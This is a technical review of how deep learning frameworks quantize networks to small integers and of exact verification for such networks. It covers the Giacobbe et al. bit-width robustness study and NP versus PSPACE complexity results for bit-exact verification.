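# Exact modelling of deep learning frameworks' quantization schemes in neural network verification

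## Quantized networks and what it means to verify one

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, for instance that no small change to a photograph will change the label the network gives it. Most verification tools treat the network as a function over the real numbers, but networks on phones, cars and other small devices often compute with small integers, usually 8 bits wide. Software such as PyTorch or Google's TensorFlow Lite (now LiteRT) first converts the network's numbers to these integers, a process called quantization.

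People quantize networks to make them smaller and faster. PyTorch's developers report in *Quantization* that quantization cuts model size and memory traffic by a factor of four, and that computation is typically two to four times faster on hardware that supports 8-bit arithmetic. But the quantized network is a different function from the original, so a proof about the original may not hold for it. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, point out that relatively little verification research addresses quantized networks, although Tesla's driving computer already runs 8-bit ones.

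### From real numbers to small integers

A typical layer of a network takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and replaces every negative result with zero:

y = max(0, Wx + b)

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) function replaces negative values with 0. With inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.2, a single neuron computes 0.5 − 2 + 0.2 = −1.3, so its output is 0. A classifier chains several layers together. The last layer produces a score for each label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score.

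Quantization replaces each real number r in this calculation with an integer q. The affine formula, with its approximate inverse, is

q = clip(round(r/s + z)),  r ≈ s(q − z)

The scale s is a positive real number, the distance between neighbouring representable values. The zero point z is the integer that stands for the real number 0. Clipping, or saturation, replaces a result that does not fit in the available bits with the nearest one that does. For example, with s = 0.05, z = 10 and unsigned 8-bit integers, which run from 0 to 255, the number 1.23 becomes 1.23 / 0.05 + 10 = 34.6. This rounds to 35, which stands for 0.05 × (35 − 10) = 1.25. Inside the representable range, here −0.5 to 12.25, the error is at most s/2. Outside that range, the error has no such limit. The number 20 would become 410, but clipping reduces that to 255, which stands for 12.25.

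Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017) set out this scheme for TensorFlow Lite in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*. They required an exact representation of zero because networks often pad the borders of an array with zeros. Krishnamoorthi (2018), in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, illustrates the drawback of this requirement with a variable that ranges from 2.1 to 3.5. Its scale has to cover everything from 0 to 3.5, so more than half of the available integers represent values that never occur.

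Published versions of the formula differ in when they add the zero point. Huang and colleagues add it before rounding, as above. Krishnamoorthi adds it afterwards, and so does torchao, PyTorch's newer quantization library, as *Source code for torchao.quantization.quant_primitives* shows. The order matters only at a tie, a value exactly halfway between two integers. PyTorch's quantize_val routine, which Supermodel's *quantize_val Class* reproduces, rounds ties to the even neighbour. If r/s = 2.5 and z = 1, adding z first gives 3.5, which rounds to 4, whereas rounding first gives 2, and adding z then gives 3. Under this rule, the two orders disagree at every tie when z is odd and at none when z is even.

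Some verifiers handle only fixed-point arithmetic, a simpler scheme in which every scale is a power of two and there is usually no zero point. With s = 1/16, for example, 1.23 becomes 19.68 and rounds to 20, which is 10100 in binary. Placing the binary point four digits from the right gives 1.0100, or 1.25. Power-of-two scales simplify the conversion between layers. A neuron's products accumulate in a wide integer, usually 32 bits, whose scale is the product of the weight and input scales, and the layer has to convert that sum to the scale of its output. If all the scales are powers of two, the conversion is a bit shift with rounding. With arbitrary scales, it is a multiplication by a real number, which Jacob and colleagues replace with an integer multiplication followed by a shift.

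Engineers can use either floating-point or power-of-two scales. AMD, which maintains the quantization library Brevitas, lists both among the design choices. FBGEMM, a Meta library of low-precision routines that PyTorch calls, has a setting that forces scales to powers of two, which is off by default. The term "fixed point" is not used consistently. Huang and colleagues use it for low-bit integer representations in general, including the affine one.

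A scale may cover a whole array of numbers (per-tensor quantization) or only the weights that feed one output channel (per-channel quantization). Krishnamoorthi found that MobileNet-v1, a small image classifier, had 70.9% accuracy in floating point but only 0.1% with one scale per weight array. Per-channel scales raised accuracy to 59.1%, and adding per-channel zero points raised it to 70.3%. Weights in different channels of the same layer had very different ranges, so a step large enough for the widest channel was too coarse to distinguish the weights in the narrowest. In Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, the weights of convolutional and fully connected layers have per-channel scales and a zero point fixed at 0. Activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, have one scale per array and a zero point that need not be 0. A verifier that allows only one weight scale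 per layer therefore cannot, in general, represent a standard LiteRT convolution.

Engineers obtain the integers in one of two ways. In post-training quantization, they train the network in floating point, run sample data through it to observe the range of each activation, and then convert it to integers. In quantization-aware training, they include the rounding and clipping in the training process so that the weights adapt to it. Jacob and colleagues found that post-training quantization was adequate for large networks but significantly reduced the accuracy of small ones, so they developed quantization-aware training. With either method, the verifier receives fixed integers with fixed scales.

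The training simulation, however, is a separate program that imitates integer arithmetic in floating point and can be slightly inaccurate. PyTorch's *Make the CUDA fake quantize logic consistent with CPU fake quantize logic* records a fix for one such inaccuracy. The simulation on Nvidia graphics processors added the zero point before rounding, while the one on ordinary processors added it after. PyTorch also offers dynamic quantization, which fixes the weights in advance but quantizes activations as the network runs. Huang and colleagues assume static quantization, in which every scale and zero point is constant during inference.

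### What a verifier proves

The property that most of this research tests is local robustness. Write F(x) for the label the network assigns to input x. Given a chosen input x₀ with label l₀ and a radius δ, the network is locally robust at x₀ if

for all x:  ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ  implies  F(x) = l₀

‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single coordinate, so for an image the formula covers every image in which no pixel value changes by more than δ. With integer inputs, there are finitely many such images, but there can still be too many to check one by one. A 28-by-28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, and with δ = 4 each can take up to nine values, which makes about 10⁷⁴⁸ images.

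A verifier returns "safe", returns a counterexample (an input within the radius that gets another label), or runs out of time. It is sound if every "safe" verdict is true, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that never returns "safe" is sound and one that always does is complete. Huang and colleagues use "exact" only for methods that are both sound and complete. Heuristic attacks, which use the network's gradients to search for an input that changes the label, can disprove a property but never prove one.

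A verifier's proof applies to the model it analyses, and quantization can make the network that runs give a different answer from that model. For example, a network whose final scores in real arithmetic are 1.23 for label 0 and 1.24 for label 1 answers label 1. Quantizing the scores with s = 0.05 and z = 10 turns both into 35. Common implementations resolve ties in favour of the first label, so the quantized network answers label 0. A sound and complete verifier for the real-valued function would still correctly certify label 1.

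Evidence suggests that quantization can make a network either more or less robust, so a safety margin may not absorb the difference. When Huang and colleagues compared four handwritten-digit classifiers with their quantized versions, the real-valued networks resisted attack better at small radii and the quantized ones at large radii.

An inaccurate model is also a more serious problem for a "safe" verdict than for a counterexample. Anyone can run a counterexample on the actual device and see whether the label changes, but there is no comparable check for a "safe" verdict, because the proof is meant to cover too many inputs to test one by one.

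### Four objects under one name

The real-valued model is the network as a function over real numbers. It leaves out the rounding and clipping of quantization and the small errors of the original network's floating-point arithmetic.

In the fixed-point model, the network computes with integers, and rounding and saturation are part of the function. The model does not support arbitrary scales or, usually, zero points. It therefore describes a deployed network only if the designers restricted the scales to powers of two.

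A third option is the framework scheme, the formula that a framework documents, with arbitrary real scales, zero points, rounding and clipping. This is much closer to practice, but it omits how a processor evaluates the formula. Google's specification warns that hardware makers may deviate slightly, with results that are not bit-exact (identical in every output bit), and it gives no rule for rounding ties. Schemes also change. PyTorch's documentation page *Quantization* (2019), last updated in May 2026, directs users to torchao and says that the older quantization package is due to be deleted.

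The last option is to verify the kernel, the routine that carries out a layer's arithmetic on a given processor. Such a proof covers the computation that actually runs, but only on that processor. PyTorch's developers once wrote a separate routine for quantizing inputs on ARM processors, which cut that step from 42.9 milliseconds to 0.34 in a test model. According to PyTorch's *Add optimized quantize function for ARM*, the general routine added the zero point before rounding, while the ARM routine added it afterwards. The developers noted in a code comment that results might differ slightly. The same network file could therefore define two different functions, depending on the processor.

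A single number is enough to distinguish all four. Meta gives an example in FBGEMM's source code, with s = 0.00214854861, z = 0 and r = 0.273939937. The true quotient r/s is just below 127.5, so the formula gives 127. FBGEMM instead multiplies r by 1/s in 32-bit floating point, which gives exactly 127.5, a tie that rounds to 128. The fixed-point row below uses a scale of 1/256, the smallest power of two that covers the same range in 8 bits.

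| Object | Integer for 0.273939937 | Real value it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Real-valued model | none | 0.273939937 |
| Fixed-point model | 70 | 0.2734 |
| Framework scheme | 127 | 0.2729 |
| FBGEMM kernel | 128 | 0.2750 |

A one-step discrepancy is harmless for most inputs, but a robustness proof covers every input within the radius, including those that land on a rounding tie and those for which two labels have nearly equal scores.

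"Exact" therefore has a clear meaning only when the writer specifies which of the four objects is being verified. Huang and colleagues call their integer program exact because it is sound and complete for the framework scheme as they write it down. A complete solver for the real-valued model and a bit-level encoding of a fixed-point network are also exact. These tools could return conflicting verdicts on what their users regard as the same network without any of them being wrong. The ambiguity also affects speed comparisons. When Huang and colleagues timed their tool against QVIP, an earlier verifier for a simplified scheme, they cautioned that the two tools' networks shared an architecture but not identical weights or computations.

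### SMT solving, integer programming and interval bounds

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula and either finds values for its variables that make it true or proves that there are none. For quantized networks, the natural variable type is the bit vector, a fixed-width integer that behaves as it does in a processor. In unsigned 8-bit arithmetic, for example, 200 + 100 gives 44, because results wrap around at 256. The user encodes the permitted inputs, the operations of each layer, and the negation of the desired property, namely that the output label differs from l₀. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that no solution exists, the network is robust. Solvers commonly translate every operation into a circuit of logic gates. Shifts, rounding and saturation are then easy to express precisely, but each multiplication adds a large circuit,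 and networks contain many multiplications.

Integer linear programming (ILP) expresses the same question as a set of linear inequalities over integer variables; if some variables may take real values, it is a mixed-integer program, or MILP. Rounding fits this format well. An integer y is the rounded value of x, with ties going up, exactly when x − 0.5 < y ≤ x + 0.5. ReLU needs a switch, a variable b that is either 0 or 1, together with a constant M larger than any value x can reach in either direction:

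y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ x + M(1 − b),  y ≤ Mb

Setting b = 1 forces y = x, and setting b = 0 forces y = 0. The solver first drops the requirement that variables be whole numbers, which makes the problem much easier, and then splits into cases wherever such a variable comes out fractional. In the worst case, each additional binary variable doubles the number of cases. No known method avoids this kind of growth in general, since exact verification is NP-hard even for real-valued ReLU networks.

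Interval bounds are fast but incomplete. The verifier computes only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. If x₁ lies between 1 and 3 and x₂ between 2 and 4, then 2x₁ − x₂ lies between 2 − 4 = −2 and 6 − 2 = 4, and after ReLU between 0 and 4. Rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers, so the verifier only has to round and clip the limits. If the lower limit for the correct label's score is above the upper limits for all the others, the network is robust. Intervals don't record how neurons depend on one another, so they can be wider than necessary. If two neurons both copy an input between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the third neuron's value is always 0, but the method reports a range from −1 to 1. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the method may fail to prove a true property. Huang and colleagues use a refined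 version that tracks some of these dependencies. Where it fails to settle the question, they reuse its limits in the integer program, so that a neuron whose input provably stays positive or stays negative no longer needs a switch.

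## The first bit-precise study: how robustness changes with the number of bits

*How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) presented the first complete verifier for networks that compute with multi-bit integers. The verifier translates a quantized network into bit-vector logic, one integer operation at a time, and passes the resulting formula to an SMT solver. The study found no general rule for how a network's robustness changes as its numbers lose bits. Removing one bit can destroy robustness at a given input, and removing another can restore it.

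### What earlier verifiers assumed

Complete verifiers of the time analysed the real-valued model. Reluplex, a well-known example, extends linear programming with special rules for ReLU. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, state the assumption behind these tools: a network running in 32-bit floating point is approximately equal to the same network over the real numbers.

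For floating point this is usually reasonable, although researchers have built counterexamples. A 32-bit floating-point number just above 1 has a rounding error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. An 8-bit fixed-point number with four binary places has steps of 2⁻⁴, or 0.0625, and rounding a result down can lose almost that much. The possible error is about a million times larger, and it can occur at every neuron.

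One earlier method for quantized networks used logic solvers but handled only binarized networks, which have one bit per number. Another used gradients to attack multi-bit networks, so it could not prove robustness.

The real-valued assumption is still common. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, note that solvers often treat networks as real-valued. They also note that the first version of VNN-LIB, the field's standard language for verification queries, did not let users specify a numeric type, which the new version does. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list 25 scored benchmarks, and their overview mentions no multi-bit integer network. The closest is a traffic-sign classifier that uses the sign function as an activation.

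### One neuron as a bit-vector formula

Giacobbe and colleagues use a fixed-point model. Every number has B bits, of which F come after the binary point, and they call this a B-bit quantization in QF arithmetic. An integer q stands for q/2^F, so 8 bits in Q4 gives steps of 1/16. To quantize a network, they multiply each weight and bias by 2^F and round to an integer. A neuron with integer inputs x₁ to x_k, weights w₁ to w_k and bias b then computes its output y in three lines:

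s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_kx_k

t = b + (s >> F)

y = min(max(t, 0), 2^F · N)

The second line shifts the sum right by F bits to return it to the original scale, which discards the lowest F bits. It then adds the bias. The third line applies ReLU with an upper limit of N, which is 7 in the main experiment.

For example, with 8 bits in Q4, weights of 0.7 and −0.4 become 11 and −6, a bias of 0.2 becomes 3, and inputs of 1.5 and 0.5 become 24 and 8.

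1. The products are 11 × 24 = 264 and −6 × 8 = −48.
2. Their sum is 216.
3. Shifting right by four bits divides by 16, giving 13.5, and discards the fraction, leaving 13.
4. Adding the bias gives 16.
5. Clipping to the range from 0 to 112 changes nothing, and 16 stands for 1.0.

In real arithmetic the answer is 1.05, and the closest available integer is 17, not 16.

In the SMT formula, each line becomes an equation between bit-vector variables. Clipping becomes a nested condition that gives 0 if t is negative, 2^F · N if t is at least 2^F · N, and t otherwise. The complete query combines these equations with the limits on each pixel and the condition that some wrong label scores higher than the right one.

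The paper's text and its encoding round negative sums slightly differently. The text describes rounding towards zero, which would turn −13.5 into −13. The encoding uses an arithmetic right shift, which rounds down and gives −14. A positive bias can lift such a sum above zero, so the difference can remain after the ReLU. In a preprint from May 2019, Giacobbe and colleagues define the operation as rounding down, which matches the shift. The proofs hold for the shift because the solver analyses the encoding.

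Another weak point is that the published robustness condition counts a tie as robust, because it requires only that no other label score higher than the right one. Software that breaks ties by choosing the first label would return a wrong answer whenever the competing label comes first. The preprint assumes that no two scores are equal, but integer outputs do not guarantee this.

### Making the formula solvable

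Bit-vector variables need enough bits to avoid overflow, but every extra bit enlarges the circuits the solver must process. The product of two B-bit numbers can take 2B bits, and a sum of k such products can take about log₂ k more, so Giacobbe and colleagues use 2B + log₂ k bits. For the 10-bit network, the preprint gives a width of 28 bits. The first layer needs this width because multiplying a 10-bit weight by an 8-bit pixel takes 18 bits and adding 784 products takes 10 more. The encoding also leaves out every product whose weight is 0.

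The order of the additions mattered most. A processor keeps a running total and adds one product at a time, so a direct translation for a neuron with 784 inputs is a chain of 783 additions, each depending on the one before. Giacobbe and colleagues instead split the sum in half, split each half again, and so on, which gives a tree with the same 783 additions but only 10 levels. Integer addition gives the same total in either order as long as no intermediate total overflows or saturates, so both formulas describe the same function. This rearrangement would not be safe for floating-point sums, where the order can change the result.

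With the chain, the solver Boolector took a median of 3 hours 25 minutes per image on a 6-bit network and reached the 16-hour limit on all networks with more bits. With the tree, the 6-bit median fell to 18 minutes, and Boolector could handle networks of up to 10 bits. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest in the preprint that the solver does not rearrange long sums by itself, but they offer little other explanation. With both layouts, the solvers Z3 and Yices2 ran out of time even at 6 bits, and CVC4 ran out of memory.

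### An example with one, two and three binary places

Giacobbe and colleagues built a network with one input and two outputs to show that robustness need not rise or fall steadily with the number of bits. The bottom output copies the input. The top output doesn't depend on the input. It is calculated by starting with 1/2, multiplying by 3/2, subtracting the result from 1, multiplying by 3/2 again, and multiplying by 8. One binary place is enough to represent every weight and bias exactly, so the only errors come from truncating intermediate results.

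| Step | Real numbers and Q3 | Q2 | Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Subtract from 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

In Q1 the first truncation makes a number too small, and subtracting that number makes the result too large. In Q2 the first truncation happens after the subtraction, so the result stays too small. The final multiplication magnifies both errors. As the number of binary places rises from one to three, the top output goes from 4 to 2 to 3.

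Suppose the input is 3/2 and an attacker can change it by up to 1. At the original input, the top output is larger than the bottom output in all three versions. The bottom output can reach 5/2, which is less than 3 and 4 but more than 2. The Q1 and Q3 networks are therefore robust, but the Q2 network between them is not.

Vulnerability behaves in the same way. For an input of 9/2, the right label belongs to the bottom output, which can fall to 5/2 if the input can change by up to 2. The top output is 2 in Q2, so Q2 is robust, but it is 4 in Q1 and 3 in Q3, so Q1 and Q3 are vulnerable. These two do not share all their attacks, since an input of 7/2 changes the label in Q1 but not in Q3.

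The effect also occurs with rounding to the nearest available value instead of truncation. Giacobbe and colleagues point out that 5/16 then becomes 1/2 in Q1, 1/4 in Q2 and 3/8 in Q3. The Q3 result comes from a tie, and a rule that sends ties to the even neighbour would give 1/4 instead, but 0.35 rounds to 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8 without any tie.

### Results on handwritten digits

The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The classifier had 106 neurons that compute, in hidden layers of 64 and 32 and an output layer of 10. The paper gives the total as 890 because it also counts the 784 input pixels. The floating-point version had an accuracy of 94.7%. After training, Giacobbe and colleagues quantized the network to between 6 and 10 bits, in Q2 to Q6 arithmetic, and always left the pixels at 8 bits.

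They tested the first 300 images in the test set. For the first 200, each pixel could change by at most 1, and for the other 100 by at most 2. Each check had a time limit of 16 hours on a workstation with 64 gigabytes of memory. They used Reluplex to check the real-valued model. At least one method ran out of time on 56 images, so the comparison covers the remaining 244. The discarded images may well have been harder. The table gives disagreements as numbers of images, converted from the paper's percentages.

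| Bits | Correct without any change | Robust | Robust only in real arithmetic | Robust only when quantized | Median solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 61 | 8 | 18 min |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 16 | 4 | 1 h 29 min |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 7 | 1 | 3 h 41 min |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 1 | 1 | 5 h 34 min |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 1 | 1 | 8 h 58 min |

The share of robust images never falls as bits are added, but the effect on individual images is irregular. Some were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10, while others became robust when the bits increased from 7 to 8. In one example from the preprint, the floating-point and 8-bit networks classify a perturbed digit as 0, while the 7-bit and 9-bit networks classify it as 5.

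The study counts an image as vulnerable even if the network gets it wrong with no perturbation. Such images make up 65 of the 74 vulnerable images at 6 bits, and therefore at least 52 of the 61 disagreements. An ordinary accuracy test would have caught them, so the disagreements at 6 bits are less alarming than they look. At 9 and 10 bits, only one image disagreed in each direction. This shows that a real-valued verdict can be wrong, but for this network and these small perturbations it was rarely wrong above 8 bits.

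Some images were vulnerable in both versions of the network, but the attack that Reluplex found did not always work on the quantized one. It failed in 8% of cases at 6 bits and in 20% at 10 bits. Giacobbe and colleagues conclude that higher precision requires more precisely targeted attacks. But these percentages correspond to about 1 image in 13 and 4 in 20, which is too few to establish a trend.

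They also tried a gradient attack designed for quantized networks. It succeeded on every vulnerable image at 10 bits but missed roughly one in ten at 7 bits. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that measure robustness only with attacks. For instance, *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports a 33% improvement in robustness under a weak gradient attack when activations went from full precision to 2 bits. Such a test cannot show whether the network became more robust or the attack became less effective.

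Exact verification took a total of 8,009 processor hours, according to the preprint, whereas Reluplex solved most of the real-valued problems almost instantly. Giacobbe and colleagues also tried a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, trained to tolerate 6-bit arithmetic. At 6 bits and with pixel changes of at most 1, the preprint reports a median time of 3 hours 39 minutes, with 3 attacks and 2 timeouts among 198 correctly classified images. With changes of up to 2, the number of timeouts rose to 34 out of 195. At 7 bits, the method could not handle the network. Henzinger and colleagues later achieved speed-ups of up to three orders of magnitude, but Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, still describe exact methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale.

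### Two shortcuts that fail

Results for the real-valued model may not hold for the quantized network, even though the real-valued model is easier to verify. The quantized network may be vulnerable where the real-valued one is robust, or robust where it is vulnerable, or both may be vulnerable but to different attacks. A real-valued proof can still be useful if it is combined with a bound on the quantization error and a proof that the winning label's margin exceeds that bound.

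The differences can matter outside image recognition. In *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) studied a network for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They report that an 8-bit version can predict flight paths more than 13 miles from those of the floating-point network.

The constructed example shows that verifying a network at one bit width does not guarantee robustness at another. Even checking the widths on either side is not enough, since Q1 and Q3 were both robust and Q2 was not. Verifying at a smaller width than the deployed one is therefore not a reliable way to save time, even though a 6-bit check took 18 minutes and a 10-bit check nearly nine hours.

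Adding bits to a trained network can change its behaviour too. In the preprint, Giacobbe and colleagues trained an 8-bit controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, then converted it to other bit widths. The 8-, 9- and 10-bit versions all achieved the maximum score in simulation, but verification showed that their outputs could differ by about 0.1 for some starting positions, the smallest difference the search could resolve. When the researchers allowed a wider range of positions, the comparison between 8 and 10 bits exceeded its 24-hour limit.

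The published paper also examines a network that predicts students' mathematics scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers encoded two copies of the network to find the largest possible gap between its predictions for two students who differed only in gender. The gap was 22 points at 6 bits, 17 at 7, 16 at 8, and 15 at 9 and 10. The average test error did not reveal these differences, as it stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points throughout. The gap shrank as bits were added to this network, but the same trend may not hold for others.

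### How close the arithmetic is to TensorFlow Lite's

Giacobbe and colleagues cite TensorFlow Lite as an example of quantization in practice. In a footnote to the preprint, they describe their scheme as similar to that of Jacob and colleagues with every zero point set to 0 and every scale set to 2^−F. Both schemes use small integers, a wide accumulator, a rescaling step and clipping. But fixing the zero points and scales in this way is a substantial restriction, and the schemes also differ in ways the footnote does not mention.

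The most important difference is the choice of scale. Giacobbe and colleagues use the same number of binary places for every weight, bias and computed neuron in the network, while TensorFlow Lite fits a scale to each array or channel. If a layer's weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, TensorFlow Lite can represent them in 8 bits with steps of about 0.004. The 8-bit network in the paper has steps of 0.0625, about 16 times coarser. Its activations use only the integers from 0 to 112, whereas TensorFlow Lite can use the full 8-bit range. The paper's 8-bit figures therefore should not be read as estimates for an 8-bit TensorFlow Lite network, which would normally be much closer to its floating-point original.

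The treatment of the bias also differs. In the paper, the bias has as few bits as the weights, and the neuron adds it after the shift. In TensorFlow Lite, the bias is a 32-bit integer on the finer scale of the accumulator, and the layer adds it before rescaling. Google's LiteRT specification keeps this arrangement. Jacob and colleagues explain that a bias affects many outputs in the same direction, so an error in it does not average out.

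Finally, TensorFlow Lite rounds to the nearest integer when it rescales, while a plain shift always rounds down, which lowers the result by nearly half a step on average. Jacob and colleagues found that even the much smaller bias from rounding ties upward significantly reduced accuracy.

These last two differences would remain even if an engineer forced TensorFlow Lite to use power-of-two scales and no zero points. In the example neuron above, the products summed to 216. On the accumulator's scale of 1/256, the bias of 0.2 becomes 51, for a total of 267. Dividing by 16 gives 16.69, which rounds to 17, while the paper's encoding gives 16. The encoding is bit-exact for hardware that truncates and adds the bias as the paper describes, but a proof based on it does not apply to a TensorFlow Lite network, even one restricted to the same scales.

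## How much harder bit-exact verification is

Giacobbe and colleagues needed hours to check the kind of images that a real-valued verifier handled almost instantly. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021), Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić asked whether the tools were slow or the problem itself was harder. They proved that one version of the problem is PSPACE-hard, whereas real-valued verification is NP-complete, and they made SMT solving hundreds of times faster. But the theorem depends on numbers with extremely large bit widths and on specifications that refer to individual bits. Verifying ordinary local robustness for an 8-bit classifier is NP-complete, as it is for the real-valued model.

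### NP, PSPACE and NEXPTIME

Complexity classes group problems by how much time or memory they require as the input gets longer. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning time limited by a fixed power of the input's length. In verification, the question is whether a counterexample exists, and the obvious certificate is the counterexample. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXPTIME resembles NP, but the certificate and the checking time may be exponentially long.

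Each class contains the one before it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it. The 2021 paper calls quantized verification harder than real-valued verification, but Lechner's doctoral thesis, *Learning Verifiable Representations* (2022), calls it only "potentially harder".

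For real-valued networks, membership in NP is not obvious, because a counterexample made of real numbers might take unlimited space to write down. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, instead use a list of which ReLUs are active as the certificate. Once the list is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find a suitable input in polynomial time. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), adds a direct proof of a size bound that an earlier argument had lacked. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer.

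### The PSPACE-hardness theorem

Henzinger and colleagues use a fixed-point model like that of Giacobbe and colleagues, except that they add the bias before the shift and let each neuron have its own shift and upper limit. The specification is a formula built from equality and bitwise AND, OR and NOT. Solving such a formula without a network is NP-complete, but they prove that verifying a quantized network against one is PSPACE-hard, even with no restriction on the inputs.

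The proof translates a standard PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, into a verification problem. An example of such a formula is "for every u and every v there is an e such that e = u XOR v", where XOR gives 1 exactly when its arguments differ. This formula is true because e can depend on both u and v. If the order changes to "for every u there is an e such that for every v, e = u XOR v", the formula is false because e must be the same for both values of v.

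The translation checks all cases at once, one per bit position. Two "for every" variables give four cases, so the network computes with 4-bit numbers:

1. The network outputs u = 0101 and v = 0011, which together list every combination.
2. The bits of e come from a free input to the network, and they record which value e takes in each case.
3. The specification requires e = u XOR v in all four positions. The input 0110 satisfies it, so the first formula is true.
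4. For the second formula, e may depend only on u, so the network keeps the first two bits of the input and repeats them. The possible results are 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111. None of them is 0110, so the formula is false.

With many variables, patterns such as 0101… would be too long to write into the specification, so the network has to generate them. The specification forces one input to be all ones. Shifting 1111 right by one place gives 0111, and shifting it by two gives 0011. Subtracting 0011 from 0111 gives 0100. Shifting 0100 right by two places gives 0001, and adding the two gives 0101.

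With k "for every" variables, the numbers must be 2^k bits wide. For thirty variables, that is 1,073,741,824 bits, but writing this width down takes only 31 binary digits, so the verification problem has a short description even though its numbers are huge. In 2022, Henzinger and colleagues revised the proof's argument without changing the result.

### Which assumptions produce the jump

Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the quantized network, because the specification language alone is in NP. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, attribute it to the specification language instead, but their own theorems show that neither explanation is complete.

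They distinguish three kinds of network. A rational network has exact fractions as weights and computes without rounding. A quantized network has weights already written in the finite-width arithmetic it uses, so a 16-bit weight takes up 16 bits of the problem description. A dynamically quantized network has exact fractions as weights and a separate instruction to run the network at a given width. The width is written in binary, so it can be exponentially larger than the length of the description. This term is unrelated to PyTorch's dynamic quantization.

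Henzinger and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of specification. A linear specification is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold. Local robustness fits this form. With ten labels, it becomes nine queries, one for each wrong label, to check whether that label can score higher than the right one. A bit-vector specification can also refer to individual bits, for instance by requiring that the last bit of an output is 0. They acknowledge that their logic can express more than the specifications people usually verify.

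| Network | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | NP-complete | not considered |
| Quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Dynamically quantized, fixed point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantized, floating point with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Dynamically quantized, general floating point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

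Bit-vector specifications do not raise the complexity of verifying a quantized network. Each input number is as long as a weight, so a program can guess an input, run the network and check the output bits in polynomial time. Alsmann and colleagues round after every addition and multiplication, while real kernels sum products in a wide accumulator. The same argument works for both. The argument fails for a dynamically quantized network, because a single input may have a billion bits.

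A binary width does not raise the complexity by itself either, since dynamically quantized networks with linear specifications remain in NP. The proof is brief and relies on a bound on the size of solutions to exact linear programs, without showing how rounding affects that bound. This column of the table therefore has weaker support for dynamically quantized networks than for the others.

The third ingredient is the network's arithmetic, which lets one bit position affect another. Fröhlich, Kovásznai and Biere isolate this effect in *More on the Complexity of Quantifier-Free Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoding*, which studies formulas without networks. When bit widths are written in binary, bitwise logic is NP-complete. Adding shifts by one place makes it PSPACE-complete, and adding shifts by any constant distance makes it NEXPTIME-complete. When widths are written in unary,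 so that a width of 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols, all of these logics are in NP.

The complexity therefore rises from NP to PSPACE only when three conditions hold: the bit width is written in binary and separately from the weights, the specification can refer to individual bits, and the network moves information between bit positions. According to the published theorems, the problem stays in NP if any one of these conditions fails.

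The two papers also differ in how they allow bit shifts, which affects the exact complexity class. Henzinger and colleagues write shift distances in binary, and their proof uses shifts of up to 2^k − 1 places. The results of Fröhlich and colleagues suggest that this version is NEXPTIME-complete, which would match the upper bound that Henzinger and colleagues mention. The networks of Alsmann and colleagues can shift only through their weights. Shifting right by m places requires a weight of 1/2^m, which takes about m bits to write, so exponentially long shifts are unavailable. Henzinger and colleagues' hardness proof therefore does not transfer directly to these networks, although Alsmann and colleagues cite it as if it did. The PSPACE-hardness result of Alsmann and colleagues probably still holds, because one-place shifts are enough to make the logic PSPACE-hard.

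Alsmann and colleagues prove the upper bound with a machine that reads the input and output numbers one bit at a time, starting with the lowest. It stores only the current position, the carries, the rounding information and which ReLUs are active, which all fit in polynomial memory. The method fails for general floating-point arithmetic because adding two numbers with different exponents requires lining up their digits first, and the machine might have to store exponentially many bits to do so. Whether that case is harder than PSPACE is an open question.

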